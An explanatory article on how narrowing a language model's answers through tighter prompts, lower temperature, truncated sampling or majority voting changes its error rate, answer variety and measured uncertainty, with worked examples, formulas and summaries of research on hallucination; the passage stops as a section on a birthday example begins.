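# How narrowing a language model's answers affects its errors, variety and expressed uncertainty

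## What it means to narrow a model's answers

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing to predict what comes next, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model with further training in answering people. A model asked the same factual question several times often gives different answers. Narrowing a model's answers means making it give fewer different answers to the same question. A user can do this by wording the question more tightly or telling the model to reply with one word, and a developer can do it by changing how the software picks words or by training the model again. The usual aim is to reduce errors. Whether that works depends on what gets narrower, and "narrowing" can refer to at least three different things.

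### From a prompt to a spread of answers

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt (the text that a user sends), it calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a special marker that ends the answer. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) describes this as a tree in which the prompt is the root, every possible next token is a branch, and every finished answer is a leaf. The probabilities at each fork depend on all the tokens before it, so an early token can determine most of what follows.

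To get the probability of a whole answer, multiply the probabilities along its path:

$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Here x is the prompt, s the answer and s_i its i-th token. If a model begins with "18" at probability 0.8 and continues with "47" at probability 0.25, the answer "1847" has probability 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 (leaving out the end marker). The output distribution consists of the probabilities of all possible answers. Nobody can list them all, but if the question is asked a few hundred times, the share of replies that give "1847" will be close to that answer's probability. Ilia and Aziz (2024) explain in *Variability Need Not Imply Error* that this distribution depends on both the network that computes the token probabilities and the rule that software uses to pick tokens. Changing the rule can therefore narrow the answers without changing the network.

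A language model ordinarily picks each token at random, with likelier tokens having a better chance, and this is the main reason its answers to the same question differ. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

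Hosted models' answers vary a little even when the software always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mainly to server load. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds rounded numbers, which slightly changes the sums. This variation is not evidence that the model lacks the answer.

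### One birth year, three ways of narrowing

Suppose a botanist named Ansgar Velde was born in 1847, and a model can place his birth in the 1840s but no more exactly. Many answers to the question "When was Ansgar Velde born?" are allowed, meaning that the question and its format permit them, whether right or wrong. Several of these, "in the nineteenth century", "in the 1840s", "1847" and "I don't know", are also valid, meaning correct or otherwise acceptable.

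A more specific question has fewer valid answers. The only valid answers to "In what year was Velde born?" are "1847" and "I don't know", because the question rules out giving just the century or decade. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, make the same point about Barack Obama's birth date, for which "August 4, 1961" and "1961" are both correct, although standard tests usually accept answers at only one level of detail.

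A narrowing instruction is wording in a prompt that leaves fewer answers acceptable, for example by restricting the format. The prompt "Was it A) 1843, B) 1847, C) 1851 or D) 1862? Reply with one letter" allows four replies, which exclude nearly all the wrong years but also "I don't know".

The third kind of narrowing concentrates the output distribution without changing the question or format, so the model gives the same answer more often. Developers can do this by lowering the temperature (a sampling setting that favours likely tokens more strongly when low) or by taking a majority vote over many replies. It can also be a side effect of preference training, in which a model learns from judgements of which of several responses is better.

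The table shows the model in each of these cases, using invented figures. In this example, the model never abstains, and when given four options, it keeps the relative weights it gave them before. Real models may not keep those weights.

| Question or change | Valid answers | What the model replies | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| In which century? | the nineteenth; "I don't know" | the nineteenth, every time | 100% |
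| In what year? | 1847; "I don't know" | 1841, 1843, 1847, 1848 or 1849, at 20% each | 20% |
| 1843, 1847, 1851 or 1862? | B | A or B, at 50% each | 50% |
| In what year? (concentrated on 1847) | 1847; "I don't know" | 1847 at 90%, the other four at 2.5% each | 90% |
| In what year? (concentrated on 1843) | 1847; "I don't know" | 1843 at 90%, the other four at 2.5% each | 2.5% |

The model's knowledge is the same in the first three rows, but its error rate rises from 0 to 80 percent and then falls to 50. The four options reduce errors because the question's writer left out three of the model's wrong candidates. Having fewer wrong answers to choose from also makes a blind guess more likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues count 364 wrong answers for each right one when the answer is a birthday in day-month format, whereas a question with four options has only three wrong answers.

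A language model's answers can be correct more often when they are less specific. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, asked Ministral 3 3B, a small model, for the birth and death dates of well-known people, and 38 percent of its answers were correct. When they reduced every answer more precise than a year to the year alone, 75 percent were correct. Many of the answers first counted as wrong had the right year but the wrong day.

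### Measuring the spread

The standard measure of how far a distribution spreads is Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\sum_y p(y) \log p(y)$$

The sum runs over all possible answers y. The result is in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. It is zero when one answer has all the probability, and for a given number of answers it is highest when all are equally likely.

For Velde's five equally likely years, the entropy is H = −5 × 0.2 × ln 0.2 = 1.61 nats, or 2.32 bits. For the concentrated distribution, it is H = −0.9 × ln 0.9 − 4 × 0.025 × ln 0.025 = 0.46 nats, or 0.67 bits. Raising e to the entropy in nats gives something like a count of answers, and Cheng and colleagues interpret a quantity of this kind as the effective number of plausible outputs. That number is 5 for the evenly spread distribution and about 1.6 for the concentrated one.

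The last two rows of the table have the same entropy, even though one model is right nine times in ten and the other is nearly always wrong. Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the answers, not on which answer is correct, so it cannot distinguish the two models. Every method that estimates uncertainty from the spread of a single model's answers has the same limit.

### Different words, different meanings

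Another defect of entropy over exact wordings is that it counts paraphrases as different answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives an example with the question "What is the capital of France?" If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 nats. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94, although the model is much surer of its answer. Grouping the two Paris answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

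Kuhn and colleagues call the second figure semantic entropy. To compute it for a real model, they sample a set of answers, use a second, smaller model to check whether the answers in each pair imply each other in the context of the question, group those that do, and take the entropy over the groups. An instruction to reply with one word can therefore remove much of the variety in wording without reducing the variety in meaning, which is the kind that matters for errors. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, makes the same distinction for factual tasks, where differences in phrasing are acceptable but differences in meaning are errors.

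How uncertain a model seems depends partly on how finely someone compares its answers. Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT when Mark Bils was born and got three dates in 1958: 22 March, 19 May and 15 August. None of these implies another, so by the test of mutual implication they have three different meanings, the most that three answers can have. But all three answers agree on the year, and 1958 is correct.

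### Errors, silence and doubt

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact, such as the "03-07" that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai's birthday. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines the term similarly, and *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) also describes confident, plausible falsehoods. Confidence matters because a false date given with a clear warning is still an error but misleads less.

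Abstention means declining to answer, as in "I don't know when Velde was born". Evaluations need to count abstentions separately from wrong answers, because two models can get similar shares of questions right but very different shares wrong. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong and abstained on 1 percent, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong and abstained on 52 percent.

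Hedging lies between a flat answer and silence. A model can signal doubt ("probably March 10, 1879", for Einstein's birth) or retreat to a vaguer claim that is more likely to be true ("1879"). Ellinger and Groh prefer the vaguer claim, on the ground that "probably" does not tell the reader whether the doubt concerns the day, the month or the year. They also put a price on vagueness. Their score treats an answer that only fixes the millennium as worthless and an exact day as worth 1, with a logarithmic scale in between:

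$$G = \frac{\log(1000/w)}{\log(1000 \times 365)}$$

where w is the width of the answer in years. A correct century then earns 0.18, a correct decade 0.36 and a correct year 0.54, while abstaining earns 0 and any wrong answer −1. For the model that can only place Velde in the 1840s, "the 1840s" earns 0.36 every time. Naming one of its five years earns 0.2 × 0.54 − 0.8, or about −0.69 on average. The penalty of −1 is a choice, and a milder one would favour guessing more.

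Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model gives its answers match how often those answers are right. The usual comparison, which Kalai and colleagues borrow from the statistician Philip Dawid, is with a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast. Likewise, about 70 percent of the answers to which a model assigns a probability of 0.7 should be correct. A model can be calibrated without having the information needed to answer correctly. For example, a model that gives each of 365 dates an equal chance of being a stranger's birthday is perfectly calibrated, but if it has to name a date, it will nearly always be wrong.

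### Many good answers, or one missing answer

A wide spread of answers often reflects a lack of knowledge, which researchers call epistemic uncertainty. When a model does not know the answer to a hard question, its distribution tends to flatten, as *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) puts it, and repeated sampling produces incompatible replies. Spread can also come from the question or the language itself, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. A request for a cat's name, for example, produces many different answers even though the model is not missing any knowledge. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that better training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but does not change how many valid answers a question has.

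Ilia and Aziz show that semantic entropy, a measure of how widely answers spread in meaning, can confuse valid variety with error. They use the question "What is a date?", which could refer to a fruit, a calendar day or an evening out. They imagine one model whose answers all differ in meaning and all fit some reading of the question, and another whose answers differ just as much but include bad ones. Both score as maximally uncertain. A third imagined model, which mostly repeats one nonsensical answer, scores as fairly certain.

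Their remedy is to sample answers, have a judge mark each as adequate or not, and use the adequate share as the measure of confidence. In tests on the OPT family of models (small and old by current standards), this measure predicted correct answers better than semantic entropy did, for both ambiguous and unambiguous questions. However, it depends on the judge. For one set of factual questions, the judge was another language model relying on its own memory, so gaps in its knowledge could also affect the measure.

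Many questions can't be clearly classed as having one answer or several. "Who was the President of the United States in 2025?" seems to have one answer but has two, because the office changed hands on 20 January. Dhingra also considers a patient who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. A good reply keeps strictly to the established facts on drug interactions but covers a wide range of possible treatments, so an instruction that narrows the whole reply improves the first part and makes the second worse.

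Low spread can also mislead. Ellinger and Groh warn that samples may agree because the model repeatedly produces a false association from its training. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) examined the 5 percent of cases in which measures of a model's own spread were lowest. Some answers were still wrong, and disagreement between different models helped to identify them.

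Before narrowing, a user who asks five times for the year of Velde's birth gets contradictory replies, which give reason to distrust them all. After narrowing, the user mostly gets one year. If that year is 1847, the correct one, the error rate falls from 80 percent to 10 percent. If it is 1843, the error rate rises to 97.5 percent, and most of the contradictions that might have exposed the error disappear. The user cannot tell from the replies alone which has happened. An evaluation of any narrowing method should therefore check whether it removes errors or only the signs that could reveal them.

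## Why choosing the likeliest answer can lower the error rate

Narrowing can help or hurt on a single question, such as the year of Velde's birth. Over many questions, if a model is calibrated, always giving its most likely answer produces no more errors on average than picking answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, and it usually produces fewer.

### Four rival answers

Suppose each of 100 questions has four possible answers, A, B, C and D, and exactly one is right. On every question, a model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, in that order. If the model is calibrated, A is right on 40 of the questions, B on 30, C on 20 and D on 10.

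With ordinary random sampling, the model answers A 40 percent of the time, and A is right 40 percent of the time, so correct A's make up 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent of all replies. Adding the other three answers gives

$$0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.30$$

so sampling gets 30 percent of the questions right. The answer with the highest probability is the mode. Here the mode is always A, and a model that always answers A gets 40 percent right.

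No other rule does better. Let p_i be the probability that answer i is right, which for a calibrated model is also the probability that the model gives it. Let q_i be how often some rule picks answer i. The rule's chance of being right is

$$\sum_i q_i p_i \;\le\; p_{\max} \sum_i q_i = p_{\max}$$

because no p_i exceeds the largest one and the q_i add up to 1. Always giving the mode achieves p_max exactly. Sampling, where q_i = p_i, ties with it only when all the answers that the model might give are equally likely. That is the case of the stranger's birthday, where naming the same date every time gains nothing.

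In the example, always choosing the likeliest answer lowers the error rate only from 70 to 60 percent, but it has a much larger effect on how consistent the answers look. Under sampling, the chance that two replies to the same question agree is also the sum of squares, 0.30. A user who put all 100 questions to the model twice would get different answers to about 70 of them, and about 30 percent of all the answers would be correct. Software could treat the disagreement as a reason to abstain. When the model always answers A, the replies agree every time and are right 40 percent of the time.

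### When the likeliest answer is wrong

If the right answer to a particular question is B, a model that samples will give it three times in ten, so someone who asks again a few times will probably see it. A model that always gives its most likely answer will say A every time.

Narrowing therefore helps on some questions and hurts on others. On the 40 questions where A is right, the chance of a correct reply rises from 0.4 to 1, which adds 24 correct answers. On the other 60, the chance drops to zero, which removes 14 correct answers: 9 where B was right, 4 where C was and 1 where D was. The net gain is 10 correct answers, even though the model gets worse at 60 of the 100 questions.

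The same accounting works for a model that is not calibrated, but the total can come out negative. For each question x, let r(x) be the probability that the model gives to the right answer, and let m(x) be 1 if the mode is right and 0 if it is wrong. The accuracy of sampling is the average of r and the accuracy of the mode is the average of m, so always giving the mode lowers the error rate exactly when

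$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x m(x) \;>\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_x r(x)$$

In words, the share of questions whose mode is right must exceed the average probability given to the right answer.

A badly calibrated model can still meet this condition. Suppose a model always gives one answer a probability of 0.9 and the only alternative 0.1, but the favourite is right just 60 percent of the time and the alternative 40 percent. Sampling is then right 58 percent of the time, so narrowing to the favourite helps a little despite the overconfidence. The condition fails when the favourite is too often a common mistake. Suppose the probabilities are again 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but A is right on only 25 of the 100 questions and B on 45, with C and D as before. Sampling now gets 28.5 percent right, and always answering A gets 25 percent. The model's probabilities are the same as in the calibrated case, so telling the two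 cases apart requires a set of questions with known answers.

### Temperature and truncation

Most software narrows a model's output gradually rather than jumping to the mode. Before each token, the network computes a score z_v for every token v in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

T is the temperature. At T = 1, the formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities. Any other temperature has the same effect as raising each of these to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5 this means squaring them, so 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01. Dividing by their total of 0.30 then gives 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. Shifting probability towards the likelier answers is called sharpening. As T approaches zero, all the probability goes to the most likely token, and always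 picking that token is called greedy decoding.

For a calibrated model, lowering the temperature never reduces accuracy. If q_i is the sharpened probability of answer i and β stands for 1/T, then

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\sum_i q_i p_i = \mathrm{Cov}_q(p_i, \ln p_i) \;\ge\; 0$$

The covariance cannot be negative because ln p rises whenever p does.

Truncated sampling removes unlikely tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The table shows each rule applied to the calibrated example, treating each answer as a single token. It also includes a vote, in which the software samples three replies and returns the most common one, breaking ties at random.

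| Rule | Chance of answering A, B, C, D | Share correct | Chance that two answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at T = 1 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 30% | 30% |
| Vote of three replies | 0.44, 0.30, 0.18, 0.08 | 31% | 32% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.9 | 0.44, 0.33, 0.22, 0 | 32% | 36% |
| Sampling at T = 0.5 | 0.53, 0.30, 0.13, 0.03 | 33% | 39% |
| Top-k sampling, k = 2 | 0.57, 0.43, 0, 0 | 36% | 51% |
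| Always the mode | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 40% | 100% |

Accuracy rises by 10 points from top to bottom, while agreement rises by 70. Truncation also rules out some right answers before the distribution has narrowed very far. Under nucleus sampling, the model never answers D, which is right on 10 of the 100 questions.

Answers usually take several tokens, and choosing the most likely token at each step does not always produce the most likely answer. Suppose a model has to name the illustrator of Velde's book. It gives Karl Berg, Karl Dahl and Karl Lund a probability of 0.2 each, and Ingrid Holm 0.4. Greedy decoding starts with "Karl", which has a total probability of 0.6, and so ends with a name that is half as likely as Ingrid Holm. The proof above applies to whole answers, so it does not guarantee that greedy decoding beats sampling.

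*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024), an early study of temperature, gave the model Pythia-12B 95 prompts for lists of 25 items, such as the 25 colours in the Olympic rings, where the true list had at most 15. The model had to keep going after it ran out of correct items. As expected, it invented more items and gave fewer correct ones as the temperature rose, but it also repeated itself less. Part of the advantage of low temperatures was therefore that the model got stuck repeating items, which is useless but seldom misleads anyone.

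Ivgi and colleagues describe repetition and invention as fallback behaviours, things a model does when it cannot continue correctly. They found that larger models, and models with more training, repeated less and invented more. When they asked for lists about people who do not exist, invented items made up about 15 percent of the output of Pythia models with under a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and over 30 percent for larger ones. None of the Pythia models abstained. These models are old and were not trained to follow instructions, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots. The study is still a reason to count every kind of failure, not only false statements, when comparing temperatures.

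### Voting over many replies

Another way to find a model's most likely answer is to ask the question many times and return the most common reply. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, named this self-consistency. They prompted models to write out their reasoning before answering, sampled 40 replies to each question and counted only the final answers. With PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, they used a temperature of 0.7 and top-k sampling with k = 40. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, this model got 74.4 percent right with self-consistency and 56.5 percent with greedy decoding. Its gain was smaller on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, from 85.2 to 88.7 percent. UL2-20B, a much weaker model, improved only from 4.1 to 7.3 percent on GSM8K.

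Voting and greedy decoding both look for something likely, but voting scored 18 points higher. Greedy decoding follows a single chain of reasoning and gives whatever answer it leads to. A vote adds together all the chains that end in the same answer, which is how it would find Ingrid Holm in the example above. Wang and colleagues expected correct chains to agree on the final answer more often than faulty ones, because there are many ways to go wrong. The method therefore relies on varied reasoning to choose a single answer. Weighting each vote by the reply's length-adjusted probability made almost no difference (74.1 percent).

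As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the mode, so its accuracy approaches the share of questions whose mode is right. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call this limit the modal ceiling. They contrast it with coverage, the chance that at least one sample is correct, which keeps rising:

$$\text{coverage} = 1 - (1 - s)^n$$

Here s is the chance that a single reply is correct and n is the number of independent replies. If C is the right answer in the four-answer example, ten replies include it at least once with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent, but a large vote will still return A. Coverage is useful if there is a way to recognise a correct answer, such as running a program against tests. Without such a check, more samples make a wrong mode more likely to win the vote. This matters even more when developers reward a model in training for matching the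 majority answer.

Bay and Yearick put the useful number of samples at a few dozen, but a vote needs more when the top answers have similar probabilities. If the model gives answer A with probability 0.4 and answer B with probability 0.3, a vote of 40 replies still returns something other than A about one time in four.

Voting among a model's replies can raise its overall accuracy while lowering the chance of a correct answer on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled 64 replies from each of two small models, at a temperature of 0.7, to each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Voting raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2 to 36.9 percent and that of Llama-3-8B from 27.3 to 31.3 percent, but it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen and 65.7 percent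 for Llama. The largest loss on a single question was 47 percentage points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 and 70. Bahuguna predicted the high share of losses from 47 of the questions and confirmed it on the other 151.

This result is close to what the arithmetic predicts for any model that is usually wrong. In the calibrated example, narrowing lowered the average error rate but raised the error rate on 60 of 100 questions. In Bahuguna's test, voting gave the wrong answer on 63 percent of the questions for Qwen and 69 percent for Llama. Voting must raise the error rate on nearly every question where the most common reply is wrong but some replies are correct. The test also shows that the overall gain was small, at 2.7 points for Qwen and 4.0 for Llama.

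Voting only on the questions where it helps could improve accuracy further. If someone who knew the answers chose the best number of samples for each question, accuracy would reach 48.6 percent for Qwen and 44.0 percent for Llama, although Bahuguna estimates that part of the improvement comes from choosing and scoring on the same samples. Agreement among the replies did not identify the questions where voting helps. Bahuguna tried a rule that took eight replies, accepted the most common answer if at least 75 percent agreed, and otherwise took a vote among 64. It used fewer samples than always voting but scored almost exactly the same. Even on the questions where replies agreed most, Qwen's majority answer was right only 52.5 percent of the time and Llama's 28.6 percent. Llama's figure was lower than on the questions with the least agreement, and Bahuguna has no explanation for this.

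The probability of the final token was no better a guide. Even when one of Qwen's replies disagreed with the majority, the letter it gave was typically more probable than the next-best letter by at least 20.4 nats, or about 700 million to one. The replies varied because their written reasoning varied, and that reasoning had settled the answer before the last token. Lowering the temperature for that token alone would therefore have had no effect. Bahuguna measured this on one small model, and larger reasoning models could behave differently.

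Reasoning can make agreement between sampled answers a weaker sign that they are correct. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning mode on and off, using five sets of questions and 74,944 samples. In all ten comparisons, two independent wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. The overall harm was limited, because reasoning also left fewer questions on which the choice between sampled answers could matter. Althoubi then tested 280 combinations of voting method, model and question set. After correction for the number of tests, no method that weighted votes by confidence beat a plain majority vote.

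Replacing the majority answer with another can also introduce errors. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) distinguishes rescues, where the change corrects a wrong answer, from regressions, where it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Two methods with the same net gain can differ greatly in how many regressions they cause. Reports on any narrowing method would be more informative if they gave both counts, because people who already rely on the answers may care more about regressions than about average accuracy.

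### Likely answers that lose

Narrowing would do little harm if models always gave the right answer when it had a substantial probability. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) measured how often models fail to do so. They put 3,000 short factual questions to each of a range of Qwen and Llama models, using greedy decoding. For each question, they added up the first-token probabilities of all the tokens that could begin an accepted form of the right answer. They counted a commitment failure when this total was at least 0.2 and the model answered wrongly.

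Among nine models trained to follow instructions, commitment failures made up 16 percent of wrong answers in the smallest models and 47 percent in the largest Llama model. Larger models made fewer errors overall but more commitment failures. The Llama model with 1 billion parameters had 401 commitment failures among 2,559 wrong answers, and the one with 70 billion had 780 among 1,659.

These figures overstate how often the model was close to the right answer. In about 80 percent of commitment failures, the first token was correct and a later one was wrong, as when the answer is Adam Smith and the model writes Adam Levine. The probability on "Adam" may have come mostly from Adam Levine, and Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate the probability contributed by each name. Cases in which the first token was wrong are clearer. They account for about 3 percent of all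 wrong answers in the smallest models, 6 percent in Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model and 10 percent in the largest Llama.

Some of these clearer cases happen because the right answer has several spellings. In one example, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, and its probability of about 0.5 was split mainly between the first tokens "Saint" (0.244), "C" (0.131) and "St" (0.115). Greedy decoding therefore chose a rival answer beginning with "Mos" (0.312). Adding up the probabilities of the spellings before choosing would have picked the right answer. Yeom and colleagues propose a decoding rule of this kind but have not tested it.

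That remedy would not help much in the large instruction-trained models, where a single spelling usually holds nearly all of the right answer's probability. Among failures at the first token, the wrong token's average probability rose from 0.31 in the smallest Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, but stayed near 0.3 in models of similar sizes without instruction training. In the largest models, it was on average about 1.5 times the right answer's total probability. Sharpening removes the right answer in these cases because it is not the most likely answer. Sampling would recover it on some questions but lose correct answers on others. Yeom and colleagues used only greedy decoding, so they did not measure which effect is larger.

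### Certain and wrong

In *Is telling a model to "not hallucinate" absurd?*, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (posting as yoavg, 2024) suggested that developers could train a model to sharpen its output distribution when a user tells it not to hallucinate. He added that this would reduce errors from random sampling only if the answer is in the model's parameters.

His condition is necessary but too weak. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 and a wrong one 0.4, the right answer is in some sense in its parameters, but sharpening still makes it disappear. The right answer has to be the model's most likely answer to the prompt the user actually wrote.

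Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, tested how much the prompt matters. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, one with greedy decoding and five at a temperature of 0.5. They then placed each question in a new setting, such as a chatty request for help with a school project or a story about two students taking a test. When greedy decoding now gave a wrong answer, they measured the model's certainty using the probability of the first token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy.

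The threshold between certain and uncertain answers was the one that best separated correct answers from wrong ones. Between 10 and 40 percent of the wrong answers counted as certain. In the school-project setting, about 20 percent of the wrong answers from Mistral-7B had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, and about 20 percent of those from its instruction-trained version had one of at least 0.9. Lowering the temperature can only make such an answer more likely. If a wrong answer has a probability of 0.9 and its one rival 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 raises the wrong answer's probability to about 0.99.

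The certain errors fell on the same questions in both settings more often than chance would predict. Simhi and colleagues measured this overlap as the share of questions with a certain error in either setting that had one in both. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, with certainty measured by first-token probability, the overlap was 27 percent, against less than 4 percent for random sets of errors of the same size. Methods that withhold uncertain answers missed a considerable share of these errors, whichever measure of certainty they used.

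The study shows that such errors exist, but not how common they are in ordinary use. Simhi and colleagues wrote the settings to cause errors, and the one with Alice and Bob includes misspellings and advice to guess rather than leave a blank. They also chose questions that the model normally gets right, so the percentages do not apply to all hallucinations. A later paper, *HACK* (2025), examines the same kind of error and again tests whether rewording a question makes a model get it wrong after consistently getting it right.

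Goldberg's condition therefore needs a qualification, because a model that has the answer under one wording may not favour it under another. In these experiments, sharpening could improve almost nothing under the original wording, since all six replies were already correct, and under the new wording it could only make the model repeat its error more consistently. A user who repeated either prompt at a low temperature would see the replies agree. Rewording the question would be more likely to reveal the problem.

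### Removing risky tokens from long answers

In a long answer, one mistake can lead to more because the model continues from it. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, had models write long factual responses and used Claude with web search to check each claim. In responses that mixed supported and unsupported claims, Qwen3-8B made an unsupported claim 50 percent of the time after another unsupported claim, and 29 percent of the time after a supported one. Part of the difference may come from topics that become harder partway through.

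In a check on 32 prompts with greedy decoding, an unsupported claim was still between 1.4 and 2.1 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. These ratios do not measure whether greedy decoding makes fewer errors in total, but they suggest that avoiding random picks is not enough to stop one error from following another.

Chakrabarti then tried a more selective kind of narrowing. A stronger model, the "oracle", runs alongside the model that writes the answer. For each candidate token x, the gap between them is

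$$\delta(x) = \ln p_M(x) - \ln p_O(x)$$

where p_M is the writing model's probability for the token and p_O the oracle's. The average gap, μ, measures how far apart the two models are overall. Chakrabarti calls the variance of the gap the decoding risk. It is high when some of the tokens that the model might pick fit the oracle's probabilities well and others fit them badly. At points where the writing model gives unusually little probability to the oracle's favourite token, the software replaces p_M with

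$$q(x) \propto p_M(x)\, e^{-\lambda(\delta(x)-\mu)^2 + \nu\delta(x)}$$

The squared term reduces the probability of tokens whose gap is far above or below the average. The software sets λ so that the variance falls to a chosen fraction, such as half. It sets ν so that the average gap stays the same, which prevents the method from simply moving the model towards the oracle's answers. Ordinary temperature cannot do this, because it uses only the writing model's own probabilities.

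In six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, this contraction cut the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the response by 35 to 74 percent. For Qwen3-8B, the share fell from 34.6 to 12.8 percent. The responses stayed about as long, made a similar number of claims and were almost as varied in wording, so the drop did not come from the models saying less.

These reductions are a best case, because Chakrabarti tried several strengths and timings on each model and reported the one that worked best after seeing the results. For four of the six models, the comparison rests on only 20 to 23 responses, so luck could have inflated the best result. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because at one fixed timing, every setting that reduced the variance also reduced unsupported claims in all six models. Chakrabarti presents the result as an upper limit on what such a method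 could achieve, not as a rule for practical use, because every step needs the stronger model, which the user could instead ask directly.

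## The proven trade-off between avoiding falsehoods and covering the truth

A model that answers every question with the same true sentence never hallucinates. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, give the example of a model whose only output is "I am a language model". Kalai and colleagues mention two more models that never err. One always replies "I don't know", and the other recites random documents from error-free training text. None of these would help someone who wants to know when Velde was born. Enough narrowing can always remove hallucinations, so the useful question is how much truth it has to remove with them.

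### Checking an answer and producing one

Theorem 1 in the 2026 *Nature* paper by Kalai and colleagues is about pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It shows that a model can fit error-free text well and still produce errors. The proof compares writing a valid text with judging whether a given text is valid.

Each text in a finite set of plausible texts is either valid (in V) or an error (in E). The training text follows a distribution p that gives errors zero probability. The model has its own distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the probability that a text it generates is in E.

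In the judging task, half the test items come from p and are therefore valid, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. Any language model can serve as the judge if it labels a text valid when p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The share of items that it labels wrongly is err_iiv, short for "is it valid", and tossing a coin would give 1/2. The theorem is

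$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, is a measure of miscalibration. Let T be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. Then δ is the difference between the share of training text that falls in T and the share of the model's own output that does.

The proof deals separately with texts above and below the threshold. The model generates each error above the threshold with a probability of more than 1/|E|. The same error appears in the judging task with a probability of 1/(2|E|), and the model mislabels it there. Each such error therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

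Below the threshold, the model mislabels every valid text. If these texts make up a share b of the training text, they make up b/2 of the judging task. The model must generate texts from below the threshold with a probability of at least b − δ. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of this probability, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The remaining probability falls on errors. Adding the results for texts above and below the threshold gives the theorem.

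Whatever makes validity hard to judge therefore also makes a model produce errors. Pretrained models seldom misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but they make errors about strangers' birthdays, which follow no pattern. In other cases a pattern exists but the model represents it badly. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The right answer is 1, so no vote over those replies could have produced it. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly.

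### A stranger's birthday

A second theorem extends the bound to questions, replacing |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. A question about a birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio is 2/364, or about 0.005.

Suppose a model is asked for birthdays it has never seen. Suppose also that the training text always answers such questions with a date, and that birthdays are spread evenly over 365 days. The model cannot tell right dates from wrong ones, so err_iiv is 1/2. The table applies the bound to four ways of answering.

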